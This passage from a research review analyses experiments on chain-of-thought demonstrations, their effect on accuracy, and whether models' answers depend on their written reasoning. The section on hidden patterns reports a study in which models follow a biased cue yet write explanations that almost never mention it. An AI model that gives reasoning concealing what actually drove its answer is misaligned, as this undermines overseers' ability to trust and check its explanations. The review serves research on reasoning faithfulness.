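The model did not copy the invalid steps. When it reached the right answer, its reasoning was almost always valid. This counts against the prediction that a model will copy the surface form of demonstrations that do not explain their steps, at least on problems it can already solve.

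The model did copy other features of the demonstrations. In another version, each question came with an unrelated solution. The question about chocolates, for example, was paired with a solution about how long Patricia should grow her hair, which used different numbers. Accuracy fell to 11.0%, lower than when the demonstrations gave only answers. The researchers read 20 of the model's solutions in this condition and found that 15 were irrelevant to the question, often featuring cats and dogs or buses and passengers. Accuracy fell to 23.1% when the steps were shuffled so that results appeared before the numbers they came from.

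The effects were weaker in models with more relevant training. With text-davinci-003, a later version, invalid steps lowered accuracy only from 54.5% to 51.5%, though irrelevant solutions still cut it to 16.2%. Flan-PaLM, which Google had trained on written solutions to similar problems, scored about 64% whether the demonstrations were valid, invalid or irrelevant.

### Separating the computation from its wording

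A written solution contains a computation and the words that connect its steps. Madaan, Hermann and Yazdanbakhsh (2023), in *What makes Chain-of-Thought Prompting Effective?*, altered the two separately, mainly in prompts for PaLM 62B. Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning*, made similar changes and tested four models, including text-davinci-002. The table shows the main changes, using the muffin problem as the example, and the percentage of GSM8K problems solved with each kind of demonstration.

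| Study and model | Change | How the muffin solution would read | Answers only | Intact solutions | Changed solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, text-davinci-002 | Invalid steps, right answer | It sold 36 + 2 = 38 in the afternoon. 38 + 16 = 54. The answer is 54. | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 |
| Madaan and colleagues, PaLM 62B | Greek letters for numbers | It sold α in the morning and β in the afternoon. α + β = λ. The answer is λ. | 10.1 | 27.4 | 25.7 |
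| Madaan and colleagues, PaLM 62B | Wrong equations | It sold 18 in the afternoon. 36 + 18 = 57. The answer is 57. | 10.1 | 27.4 | 24.4 |
| Madaan and colleagues, PaLM 62B | Equations only | 36 + 18 = 54. The answer is 54. | 10.1 | 27.4 | 10.0 |
| Ye and colleagues, text-davinci-002 | Wrong intermediate results | Half of 36 is 28. 36 + 28 = 64. The answer is 64. | 26.5 | 57.5 | 16.5 |
| Ye and colleagues, text-davinci-002 | Blanks for intermediate results | Half of 36 is (blank). 36 + (blank) = 54. The answer is 54. | 26.5 | 57.5 | 29.5 |
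| Ye and colleagues, text-davinci-002 | Equations only | 36 / 2 = 18. 36 + 18 = 54. The answer is 54. | 26.5 | 57.5 | 45.5 |

Both studies found that the wording matters. Removing the wording eliminated the whole gain for PaLM 62B and about two-fifths of the gain for text-davinci-002. Unusual wording can also lower accuracy. When Madaan and colleagues put the solutions into the passive voice, the accuracy of Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, fell by 12.6 points to 53.0%.

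Wrong numbers in the demonstrations lowered PaLM 62B's score by only 3 points, but they lowered text-davinci-002's by 41 points, to below its score with no reasoning. The studies used different models and different demonstrations, so the reason for the gap is unclear. Text-davinci-002 may have been better at learning the errors as part of the task. Wrong final answers may also reduce accuracy more than invalid steps do, since the same model still performed fairly well when the demonstrations had invalid steps but right answers. Neither study tested this directly, and text-davinci-002's scores with answers only differed (15.4% and 26.5%), so the two tests of that model were not equivalent.

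On other tasks, the effect of errors depended on how obvious the task was. Madaan and colleagues asked PaLM 62B whether sentences such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" were plausible. The intact demonstration explains that Murray plays basketball and that being perfect from the line is part of basketball. When a randomly chosen sport replaced the correct one, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 46.0%, compared with 71.1% when the demonstrations gave only answers. The researchers suggest that a word problem makes clear what to do even if the sums in the demonstrations are wrong, whereas the sports demonstrations have to show that the task is to compare the player's sport with the sport the action belongs to. When the task was to sort numbers, demonstrations that put the numbers in the wrong order led to slightly higher accuracy than correct ones, 64.8% against 60.6%.

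Madaan and colleagues concluded that the reasoning in demonstrations mainly shows a model what the task is. Ye and colleagues put more weight on the computation itself, and a further experiment, in which the model had to join the last letters of two words, supports their view. Some demonstrations left the letters blank and others left the joined result blank, so each kind showed only part of the procedure. Mixing the two kinds worked better than using either alone, which suggests that the model combined the parts. The researchers then chose demonstrations that were similar to the new question but different from one another. Compared with random demonstrations, these raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002 by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 8.5 points on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. This is consistent with the prediction that varied examples help.

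### Newer models gain little

By 2025, many models wrote step-by-step solutions without seeing any demonstrations. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared prompts with and without demonstrations on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. They tested Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters, Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion, and several others. Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

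The researchers first found a fault in the scoring. Widely used evaluation programs took the last number in a GSM8K solution as the answer, even when the model had boxed a different number, so they marked some correct zero-shot answers wrong. The demonstrations ended with "the answer is" and a number, so models that had seen them tended to finish in a way the programs could read. Under the old scoring, demonstrations helped somewhat even when the researchers replaced the question and reasoning with "xxx" and left only the closing phrase intact. Once they corrected the scoring, the advantage of few-shot prompts disappeared.

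Cheng and colleagues then tried seven ways of choosing demonstrations. For most models, none clearly beat the zero-shot prompt. When they varied the number of demonstrations, the few gains on GSM8K were around 0.2 points, and nearly every few-shot prompt did worse than zero-shot on MATH. Solutions written by stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1, worked better than ordinary ones and occasionally beat zero-shot, though later work found that even high-quality demonstrations can harm reasoning models. Weaker and older models, such as Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B, improved substantially with demonstrations. The researchers compare this to the way novices need worked examples but experts do not.

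Cheng and colleagues tested whether the stronger models used the demonstrations at all by replacing half the words with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word. In most cases accuracy barely changed. Attention maps for Qwen2.5-7B also showed little weight on the demonstrations. The researchers concluded that strong models tend to ignore them.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Attention weights do not measure how much a piece of text affects the answer, and a stable average can hide changes on individual problems. Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without demonstrations and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 problems were wrong both times. With the demonstrations, the model solved 92 problems it had previously missed and missed 91 it had previously solved. It always picked its most probable next token, so random sampling cannot explain the difference.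 Any change to the prompt, even a meaningless one, might have had a similar effect. A problem-by-problem comparison with the scrambled demonstrations would help to test this.

### When the reasoning comes between the demonstrations and the answer

A model can ignore the demonstrations in a mathematics prompt because the question contains everything it needs. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied tasks where the model has to infer a rule from the demonstrations. In one task, the rule is to keep whatever follows the first zero in a list, so 81, 18, 0, 41, 0, 89 becomes 41, 0, 89. The demonstrations contain only inputs and outputs. The researchers told the model either to answer immediately or to write reasoning first.

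Across 16 models and nine sets of tasks, models scored an average of 5.1 percentage points higher when they answered at once than when they reasoned first. The researchers varied the number of demonstrations from 3 to 15 on two tasks, and the gap grew as they added more. They suspected that the reasoning weakened the demonstrations' influence by putting more text between them and the answer.

To test this, the researchers told six models to write irrelevant text before answering. Some prompts asked for one, two, four or eight of Shakespeare's sonnets, at about 150 tokens each. Others asked the model to count down to one from 50, 100, 200 or 400. This text moved the answer further from the demonstrations but contained no reasoning about the task. Accuracy generally fell as the text got longer. In another test, the researchers took reasoning that a model had already written, removed the final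 answer, and placed the rest before the demonstrations. The model could still read the reasoning, but the demonstrations were again next to the answer. Accuracy rose substantially but remained lower than when the model answered immediately.

Distance therefore seems to matter, although reciting irrelevant text may also distract a model. But distance cannot be the whole explanation, because on two of the tasks irrelevant text did less harm than real reasoning, even when it was longer. The content of the reasoning must have caused some of the errors, and further tests suggest how. Models were worse at stating the rule than at applying it once the researchers had told them the rule.

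Sometimes a model stated the wrong rule and still gave the right answer. For example, Llama 3.1 405B saw three examples of the task with the zeros and then received the list 18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93. It wrote a short program for a complicated rule about numbers larger than the ones after them. The program would have produced 89, 21, 53, 40, but the model gave the correct answer, 53, 40, 93. The model seems to have bypassed its written rule and drawn the answer from the demonstrations.

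It is less clear how common such cases are. On MiniSCAN, a task that involves translating invented words, models that wrote reasoning answered 16.7% of the questions correctly. In separate runs, they found the rule and also applied it correctly in only 5.3% of cases. Zheng and colleagues take the difference as a sign of implicit reasoning, but a model may state a rule correctly in one run and wrongly in another.

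The experiment with sonnets is clearer evidence that a model can bypass its written reasoning. A model that answers correctly after reciting Shakespeare cannot have taken the answer from the sonnet. When the demonstrations contain the information needed for the answer, the model can use that information directly. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the accuracy gap may be different for current ones.

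### Do demonstrations mainly convey format?

Min et al., Wang et al. and Cheng et al. all conclude that demonstrations mainly convey format, but they mean different things by "format". Cheng et al. mean largely how the solution ends, while Wang et al. include writing steps that are relevant to the question and in a sensible order. A demonstration of halving 36 and then adding the result to 36 has a format in both senses, but it also shows a procedure.

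The evidence for the narrow claim is good when a strong model works on familiar math problems. Correcting the scoring removed the benefit of demonstrations, and scrambling their content made little difference. The broader claim is supported by the models that wrote valid solutions after reading invalid ones, because they cannot have learned the valid steps from those demonstrations.

The main evidence that more than layout matters comes from tasks where the demonstrated procedure made a difference. Wei and colleagues tried to write demonstrations that would get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of the researchers failed despite their best efforts, while a third wrote a solution that worked perfectly. All three wrote out steps, so the choice of steps probably made the difference. The effect of the wrong intermediate results in Ye and colleagues' demonstrations is also hard to explain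 by layout alone, because the layout was intact.

Defenders of the format view can argue that the model was already able to reverse a list and needed the right prompt to do so. Experiments on familiar tasks cannot rule this out. A better test would teach a procedure that the model could not have seen in training, using two sets of demonstrations that look alike but follow different rules. So far, demonstrations seem to convey little beyond layout when a model has already mastered the task, though they can convey steps when it has not.

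### Why accuracy does not settle whether a model uses its reasoning

The probability of a right answer depends on both factors introduced earlier:

p(right answer | P, D) = Σ p(C | P, D) × p(right answer | P, C, D)

The sum runs over every chain of thought the model might write. Demonstrations can raise the sum by improving the reasoning, by making the model rely more on its reasoning, or by helping the model answer without it. Accuracy alone does not show which of these happened.

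Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 word problems without writing any reasoning, and 60 after seeing demonstrations. It would score 60 whether it took all 60 answers from its written reasoning, or took 40 from the reasoning and still got the other 20 directly from the question while writing out reasoning for them too. If an experimenter inserted a mistake into each of the 60 correct solutions, and the model never corrected one, 60 answers would change in the first case and 40 in the second.

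A model can also come to rely more on its reasoning without becoming more accurate. For example, a model might solve 95 of the problems directly from the question, then learn from demonstrations to copy the last number in its working into the final line. It would still solve 95, because its working is nearly always right, but inserting a mistake into the working would now change its answer. Cheng and colleagues could not have detected this change by comparing scores.

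The same example shows that a model can learn only a format from its demonstrations and still use its reasoning. Copying the last computed number is part of the format, and it makes the 18 in the muffin problem affect the answer. The models that saw invalid demonstrations in Wang and colleagues' experiment may likewise have depended on the valid steps they wrote. Most of the experiments so far in this section changed D and compared the scores. Testing whether the reasoning is necessary requires keeping D fixed and changing C, because a model could ignore its demonstrations and depend entirely on its reasoning, or the reverse.

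### Demonstrations with a hidden pattern

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) altered demonstrations to test whether a model's reasoning mentions their influence. They reordered the options in multiple-choice demonstrations that included reasoning, so that the right answer was always (A). They then gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, an early Anthropic model, new questions for which (A) was wrong. In other prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer.

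Both cues made the models more likely to give wrong answers, and in the worst case accuracy fell by 36 points over 13 sets of tasks. The models often wrote reasoning that supported the answer the cue pointed to. The researchers read 426 explanations for such answers, and only one mentioned the cue.

The model failed to disclose the pattern in its reasoning, but the pattern may still have affected the answer through that reasoning, as with the black squares in Zaman and Srivastava's later experiments. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* trained a model to resist such cues.

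### Demonstrations that split a question into parts

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. Their demonstrations showed a model how to split a question into subquestions, answer each one, and use the results to answer the original question. For the muffin problem, the first subquestion might be "What is half of 36?" and the second "What is 36 plus 18?"

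The researchers tested two ways of having the model answer a question through subquestions. In one, the model wrote the subquestions and their answers in a single continuous text, as in an ordinary chain of thought. In the other, called factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a fresh prompt that did not contain the original question, and a final prompt combined the answers. The researchers then cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes and counted how often the final answer changed.

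Factored decomposition made answers much more sensitive to these changes than ordinary chain of thought did. It was less accurate than chain of thought but more accurate than answering without reasoning. The single-text version generally fell between factored decomposition and chain of thought. This is among the better evidence that the form of the demonstrations can affect whether a model uses its reasoning, because the researchers changed the reasoning itself.

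The largest effect is not due to the demonstrations alone. Factored decomposition puts each subquestion in a separate prompt, so a model answering "What is half of 36?" has not seen the bakery question and cannot look ahead to the total, whatever it has learned from the demonstrations. The smaller improvement from the single-text version is a better measure of what the demonstrations can do on their own.

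Later work by Jia and Mu and by Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane gives reason to be cautious about inserted mistakes, and that caution applies to these results too. Researchers have since tried selecting demonstrations by how faithful their reasoning is, which lets the model see the whole question.

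## Experiments that apply teaching methods to prompts

Studies of students suggest that learners get more out of a demonstration when they explain it, compare it with the new problem, or see many examples in a well-chosen order. Researchers have tried versions of these methods with language models. The newer studies focus on reasoning models, and their results conflict on whether demonstrations help such models at all.

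### What developers advise

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide for o3, o4-mini and similar models, recommends trying a prompt without examples first and adding a few if necessary. OpenAI now lists the guide among its legacy documentation. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) advises against few-shot prompts for DeepSeek-R1 because they lower performance on complex tasks.

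Other developers recommend demonstrations. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, suggests giving each example as a problem, a method and an answer, because worked examples shape how Claude thinks through similar problems. An earlier guide, Anthropic's *Extended thinking tips*, said that leaving the method up to Claude might work better. Google's *Thinking prompting guide* also recommends several examples, although its sample prompt contains only geography questions with one-line answers. OpenAI's newest guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, gives no advice on demonstrations. The guides include no test results for these recommendations.

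The right advice probably depends on the task. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five sentiment levels rose from 76.8% with no examples to 91.3% with 30. The boundary between neighbouring levels is a convention that the model can learn from examples but not from the review itself. Mathematics problems seldom depend on such conventions. The model also matters, in a way that resembles expertise reversal. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) found that proprietary models gained less from demonstrations than open ones, and attributes this to their stronger prior training.

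### Long solutions from a stronger model

Demonstrations might hurt reasoning models only because people wrote most of them for older, weaker models. To test this, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, used reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 instead. For each test question, a search program found the most similar problems in a collection of 114,000 and put one or more of them in the prompt with their solutions. The test questions came from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers tested three Qwen3 models and two models DeepSeek distilled from R1.

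All five models did worse with demonstrations on both tests. One demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points on AIME and 1 to 5 on GPQA. Three demonstrations lowered it by up to 35 points on AIME and 4 to 8 on GPQA. The distilled models had trained on traces from R1, so an unfamiliar style cannot explain their losses.

Wang and colleagues identify two causes. A model may mistake a similar-looking problem for the same problem and copy its steps, or it may fail to carry over a useful strategy. They illustrate the second with a question about a row of 16 chairs in which nobody may have a neighbour on both sides. The demonstration turns a rule about neighbours into a list of forbidden pairs, such as A–B and B–C. The same approach would work for the chairs with forbidden triples, such as chairs 1, 2 and 3, but the model instead assumed that no two people could sit next to each other.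 This wrongly rules out seating people in chairs 1 and 2 with chair 3 empty.

Their main example of copying is less convincing. The question is about numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The demonstration uses the same digits for another purpose, and its solution splits them into two groups that each add up to about 18. The model then concludes that the digits in the odd positions and those in the even positions each add up to 18. This is true, although Wang and colleagues treat it as an error. The digits add up to 36, so the two sums differ by an even number, and divisibility by 11 requires that difference to be a multiple of 11. The difference must therefore be 0 or 22. It can't be 22, because four of the digits would then have to add up to 7, and the smallest possible total is 10. So the difference is 0, and each sum is 18. The model may have copied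 the 18 without deriving it, but this step did not make its solution wrong.

The evidence for both causes is individual cases like these, with no count of how often each occurs. Length could be another cause. The R1 traces for AIME averaged 6,142 tokens, plus 751 for the final write-up, so three demonstrations took about 20,700 tokens. The models had at most 32,000 tokens of context. If that limit covered both the prompt and the output, as it usually does, they had about 11,000 tokens left for their own reasoning. This could explain much of the loss with three demonstrations, but probably less of the loss with one.

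*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) also suggests that the total length of the demonstrations affects accuracy. In one setting, replacing random demonstrations with retrieved ones, which were much longer, cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. When the researchers used fewer retrieved demonstrations, so that their total length matched that of the random ones, accuracy returned to about 68.1%.

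### Extracting a method before solving

Wang and colleagues first tried a simple remedy, two-step inference. The model writes its reasoning with the demonstration in view. The researchers then remove the demonstration, and the model answers from the question and its own reasoning:

C comes from p(C | P, D), then A comes from p(A | P, C)

Removing the demonstration before the model answered gave higher accuracy than an ordinary prompt with one demonstration, but lower accuracy than a prompt with none. The first two methods produce the reasoning in the same way and differ only in whether the model can see the demonstration when it answers. The demonstration was therefore probably affecting some answers directly rather than through the written reasoning. Removing it also frees up space, which may account for part of the improvement. The remaining loss compared with the prompt without a demonstration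 presumably comes from worse reasoning.

Their fuller method is Insight-to-Solve (I2S). For example, the new question might be the muffin problem, and the demonstration might ask how many more newspapers a shop sold on Saturday than on Sunday, if it sold 40 on Saturday and a quarter as many on Sunday.

1. The model compares the two questions without solving either. Both give the second amount as a fraction of the first, but one asks for a difference and the other for a total.
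2. It reads the demonstration's solution and notes which methods should carry over, such as working out the second amount before combining the two.
3. The researchers remove the solution, and the model works on the new question with its notes: half of 36 is 18, and 36 + 18 = 54.
4. It gives its answer from the new question and this reasoning.

A longer version, I2S+, adds as many as three rounds in which the model suggests checks on its reasoning, chooses the most promising one and revises. The table compares both versions with prompts that contain no demonstrations. The columns headed "vote" show results when the model solves each problem several times without demonstrations and its most common answer is taken as final.

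| Test and model | One attempt | Vote of 3 | I2S | Vote of 32 | I2S+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
| AIME, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 |
| AIME, Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 39.3 | 41.3 | 44.7 | 42.7 |
| GPQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.3 | 53.1 | 53.3 | 55.7 | 55.2 |
| GPQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.5 | 59.5 | 59.6 | 60.3 | 63.0 |
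| GPQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 39.0 | 40.1 | 40.3 | 41.9 | 42.4 |

I2S beats a single attempt by 4 to 6 points on AIME, but it also runs the model several times per question. Wang and colleagues consider a vote among three attempts the fairest comparison, because I2S shows the model the new question three times. I2S beats that vote by 1.3 to 2.7 points on AIME and by at most 0.2 on GPQA. AIME 2025 has 30 problems and the researchers ran each test five times, so the AIME lead is two to four more correct answers out of 150. I2S+ does worse than a vote among 32 attempts on AIME for all three models and better on GPQA for two. The I2S+ scores are also biased upward, because each one uses the number of revision rounds that scored highest on that test.

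GPT-4.1 gained the most from I2S, rising from 34% to 48% on AIME. It is not a reasoning model, so the extra stages may have helped mainly by making it write more. The gain for o1-mini, an early reasoning model, was 2.7 points. I2S seems to prevent the harm from long demonstrations, but there is little evidence that the demonstrations add much.

Of all these methods, I2S comes closest to self-explanation. The good solvers in the 1989 physics study also worked out what a step was for, and later looked back at only a line or two of the example. But those students explained the examples before they saw the problems, while I2S shows the model the new question from the start, so its notes are more like a hint for one problem than something learned. Wang and colleagues also did not compare the notes with a plain paraphrase of the solution, the comparison Hausmann and VanLehn used to separate explaining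 from restating.

With I2S, the model can no longer see the solution, so it cannot take its answer directly from there. It can still take the answer from the question without using its written reasoning. Nobody tested whether changing the notes or the reasoning changed the answer, so the higher scores do not show that the answer depended on the reasoning.

### Up to 128 demonstrations

*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used far more demonstrations, up to 128 in one prompt, with much shorter solutions. The solutions came with the datasets, which were the geometry and number theory problems from MATH, and DetectiveQA, a set of questions about detective novels. The paper tested four non-reasoning models, including Llama 3.3 70B, and four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models.

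The ordinary models improved steadily with more demonstrations on classification tasks, such as sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories. On reasoning tasks, their results were unstable and often got worse, even for Llama 3.3 70B. The reasoning models generally improved on mathematics. When the number of demonstrations increased from 16 to 128, geometry scores rose from 57.6% to 67.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 66.2% to 73.1% for Qwen3-14B.

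This is nearly the opposite of what expertise reversal would predict, since the models that already reasoned well gained the most. But the improvement was less regular than Chung and colleagues suggest. Qwen3-14B scored slightly lower on geometry with 64 demonstrations than with 16, so its whole gain came from the last doubling in the number of demonstrations. Its score on DetectiveQA fell from 76.0% to 72.7%.

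Chung and colleagues then tested whether the models were learning procedures from the demonstrations. They kept every question and final answer but replaced all the solutions with copies of the first one. This made little difference with 16 demonstrations, but with 128 it lowered Qwen3-8B's geometry score from 67.0% to 65.8% and Qwen3-14B's from 73.1% to 70.6%. The researchers call this direct evidence that the models absorb procedures.

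The evidence is fairly weak. The differences come to 6 and 12 of the 479 geometry problems in the MATH test set. The models also kept much of the benefit of extra demonstrations without matching solutions. Going from 16 to 128 demonstrations raised Qwen3-8B's score by 9.4 points with matching solutions and by 8.1 with copies of a single solution. Qwen3-14B kept about half of its gain with the copies. Procedures may well have contributed to the gains, but something else in the longer prompt did too.

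Qwen3-14B also wrote 24% fewer tokens of reasoning on geometry with 128 demonstrations than with 16, although it solved more problems. The researchers suggest that the model had learned the procedures and needed less deliberation. That would fit the prediction that written steps matter less as skill grows. However, the dataset solutions are short, and the model may have imitated their brevity. The answer may also depend just as much on the shorter reasoning, because the cut text may have been repetition that had no effect.

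With 128 demonstrations, turning off the models' thinking lowered accuracy on both kinds of mathematics. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry fell from 73.1% to 65.8%. Writing the reasoning therefore helped on average. An experimenter would have to cut or alter the reasoning with both 16 and 128 demonstrations to find out whether more demonstrations make the answers depend on it more.

### Similar examples and smooth sequences

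Chung and colleagues also tested how to choose demonstrations. They used an embedding model, which turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, to find the training questions most and least similar to each test question. The most similar questions worked best for sorting the bank's messages, but on geometry, number theory and DetectiveQA they worked worse than both the least similar questions and the original, unselected set.

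One of their cases shows how similarity can mislead, because the retrieved problem looks like the test question but needs a different method. The test question gives a right-angled triangle with shorter sides of 60 and 80, and a line from the right angle that meets the longest side at 90 degrees. The retrieved problem also has right-angled triangles in a diagram, but its solution relies on 60-degree angles and repeated halving, which don't apply to the test triangle.

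This result gives some support to the prediction that varied demonstrations work better, though choosing the least similar questions is not the same as choosing varied ones. Ye and colleagues had improved text-davinci-002's performance with demonstrations that were similar to the new question but different from one another. Perhaps similarity hurts performance only when every demonstration is similar to the new question in the same way.

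The order of the demonstrations also mattered. The researchers put the same demonstrations in five random orders and measured how much accuracy varied. The variation was small on classification tasks, but on reasoning tasks it grew as they added demonstrations. The results were less consistent when they repeated the test with new demonstrations. On geometry, the standard deviation for Qwen2.5-14B rose from 0.8 points with 16 demonstrations to 1.6 with 90, but on number theory, the standard deviation for Qwen3-14B stayed below one point with up to 128 demonstrations.

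To find better orders, Chung and colleagues borrowed an idea from textbooks, in which each topic leads gradually to the next. They embedded each complete demonstration as a vector e and measured how sharply the sequence turns at each one:

θᵢ = the angle between (eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁) and (eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ)

Suppose three demonstrations lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2. The order 0, 1, 2 continues in one direction, so the angle between its two steps is 0 degrees. The order 1, 0, 2 reverses direction, so the angle is 180 degrees. Across random orders of 128 demonstrations, those with larger average angles tended to have lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.55.

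The researchers order the demonstrations by treating them as places to visit and looking for a route that keeps neighbours close together and avoids sharp turns. They then cut the route at its longest link to get a start and an end. With 64 geometry demonstrations, this ordering raised the score of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI reasoning model, from 75.4% to 80.8% and that of Qwen3-14B from 65.1% to 68.9%. The effect on number theory was smaller and sometimes slightly negative.

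A control experiment is more persuasive. The researchers used the same demonstrations and again kept neighbours close together, but made the turns as sharp as possible. The smooth order did better in all 16 comparisons, by 0.2 to 7.7 points.

Smoothness seems to matter, but the comparison with a textbook is too strong. Reversing a sequence leaves the angles unchanged, so it is equally smooth whether the hardest problem comes first or last. The measure can show that neighbouring demonstrations are related, but not that the basic ones come first.

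### Why the two studies disagree

Wang and colleagues report that demonstrations hurt reasoning models and that adding more does more harm. Chung and colleagues report that adding more generally helps, but their experiments differ from Wang's in almost every respect.

| | Wang and colleagues | Chung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions | Long traces from DeepSeek-R1 | Short solutions from the datasets |
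| Number in the prompt | 1 to 3 | 16 to 128 |
| Choice of demonstrations | Most similar to the question | Unselected in the main tests |
| Comparison | No demonstrations | Mainly fewer demonstrations |
| Reasoning models | Qwen3 up to 8B, R1 distilled into 7B and 32B models | Qwen3 8B and 14B, QwQ 32B, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Tasks | AIME 2025 and GPQA | MATH and DetectiveQA |

Both studies found that demonstrations resembling the question can mislead. This may explain much of the disagreement about the overall effect, since Wang and colleagues used only the most similar problems they could find.

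An improvement between 16 and 128 demonstrations does not show that 128 are better than none. Cheng and colleagues had found that nearly every few-shot prompt did worse than a zero-shot prompt on MATH, though mostly with ordinary models and far fewer demonstrations. Both results would be right if accuracy fell with the first few demonstrations and recovered as more were added.

Total length can't be the whole explanation. The longest context that Chung and colleagues used, about 131,000 tokens, holds a few hundred of the short solutions, so 128 of them probably take up more space than three R1 traces. But that context also left the models far more room to reason than the 32,000 tokens in the other study. R1 traces are also full of false starts and corrections, which may make them harder to use than short solutions to the same problems.

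Differences between the models are a less likely explanation, because both studies included Qwen3-8B. Task difficulty might matter, since AIME problems are generally harder than MATH problems. A direct test would give one model the same problems with 0, 1, 3, 16 and 128 demonstrations, using long and short solutions to the same examples, and leave it enough room to reason each time. This test might still not explain why extra demonstrations helped QwQ but hurt Llama 3.3 70B.

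### Demonstrations that a model writes for itself

Some experiments have more directly tested the prediction that a model's own explanations should help more than supplied ones. Zhao, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are In-context Teachers for Knowledge Reasoning*, cite the 1989 physics study as an inspiration. They gave GPT-3.5 questions with their correct answers, asked it to explain how to reach each answer, and used five of these explanations as demonstrations for new questions. They tested this method on two sets of medical exam questions, MedMCQA and MedQA, and on StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions.

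On MedQA, the model scored 52.1% when the demonstrations had no reasoning, 55.6% with human-written explanations and 57.5% with its own. On StrategyQA, the scores were 46.8%, 56.1% and 58.5%. On MedMCQA, its own explanations did no better than the human-written ones. The researchers also asked for five different explanations of each answer and included only one, picked at random, in the prompt. This added between 1 and 3.5 points.

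Incorrect explanations worked almost as well as correct ones. When the researchers had the model justify wrong answers and used those justifications as demonstrations, accuracy fell by less than one point on each of the three tests. The explanations must have helped for some reason other than the medical facts in them.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the wording matters most. They draw on a theory that people remember things better in conditions similar to those in which they learned them. A model may likewise make better use of demonstrations that resemble its training text, and its own explanations should resemble that text closely. In a test of five models on medical questions, four did best with their own explanations. Llama 2 7B scored 30.6% with its own explanations, 28.4% with no reasoning in the demonstrations, and 18.1% with explanations from GPT-3.5, a much stronger model.

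The researchers then fine-tuned some of the models on another model's explanations before asking them to write demonstrations for that model. After this training, Mistral 7B's explanations raised the score of Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini model from 54.4% to 59.3%. Phi-3-mini had scored 57.1% with its own explanations. This supports the idea that familiar wording helps, but familiarity can't be the only factor, because Phi-3-mini's own explanations should be the most familiar to it.

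Unlike a student, a model does not learn from writing an explanation, so any benefit in a new prompt has to come from the explanation's text. An imitation written by another model can therefore work just as well, or better.

Zhao and colleagues checked the explanations for what they call faithfulness, keeping only those that led the model back to the given answer. But the model could see the question during this check, so it might have reached the answer without using the explanation. The check also did not cover the reasoning the model later wrote for new questions.

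Chung and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models, which wrote their own solutions to the training problems. With 128 demonstrations on number theory, Qwen3-14B scored 94.4% with its own solutions and 91.2% with those from the dataset. Llama 3.1 8B did better on geometry with its own solutions, even when the researchers chose only those with wrong answers. It scored 35.6% with 16 of these and 23.6% with the correct dataset solutions.

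The researchers conclude that a model's own solutions also work better than a stronger model's, but on number theory this depended on the number of demonstrations. With 16 or 32, Qwen3-8B did 2 to 3 points better using Qwen3-14B's solutions. Its own solutions were better by 3 points with 64 demonstrations and by 7 with 128. In the repeated number theory tests, the advantage of a model's own solutions over the dataset's was larger for Qwen3-14B than for Qwen3-8B at every number of demonstrations, although the researchers expected it to shrink in stronger models.

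## Experiments on task difficulty and model ability

Demonstrations can change which problems a model solves, so it is hard to measure how they affect its use of written reasoning. Models depend much more on their written reasoning when they could not have found the answer without it. If a model seems to rely on its reasoning more after seeing demonstrations, the cause may be that it now solves harder problems.

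### Larger models that depended less on their reasoning

Lanham and colleagues ran most of their tests on an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters. It answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions after the words "Let's think step by step", with no demonstrations. When they cut the reasoning short, they found that the reasoning had changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Without any reasoning, the model got 28% of the algebra problems right and 96% of the easiest science questions.

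How much the answers depended on the reasoning did not simply follow how much it raised accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet the answers depended on it more than in any other set except AQuA. The reasoning must have turned some wrong answers into right ones and about as many right answers into wrong ones.

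The researchers then compared models of different sizes by counting how often each gave the same answer with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. They repeated this with sums of 2 to 16 numbers to control the difficulty. Answers with and without reasoning matched more often for larger models and easier sums. Lanham and colleagues concluded that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

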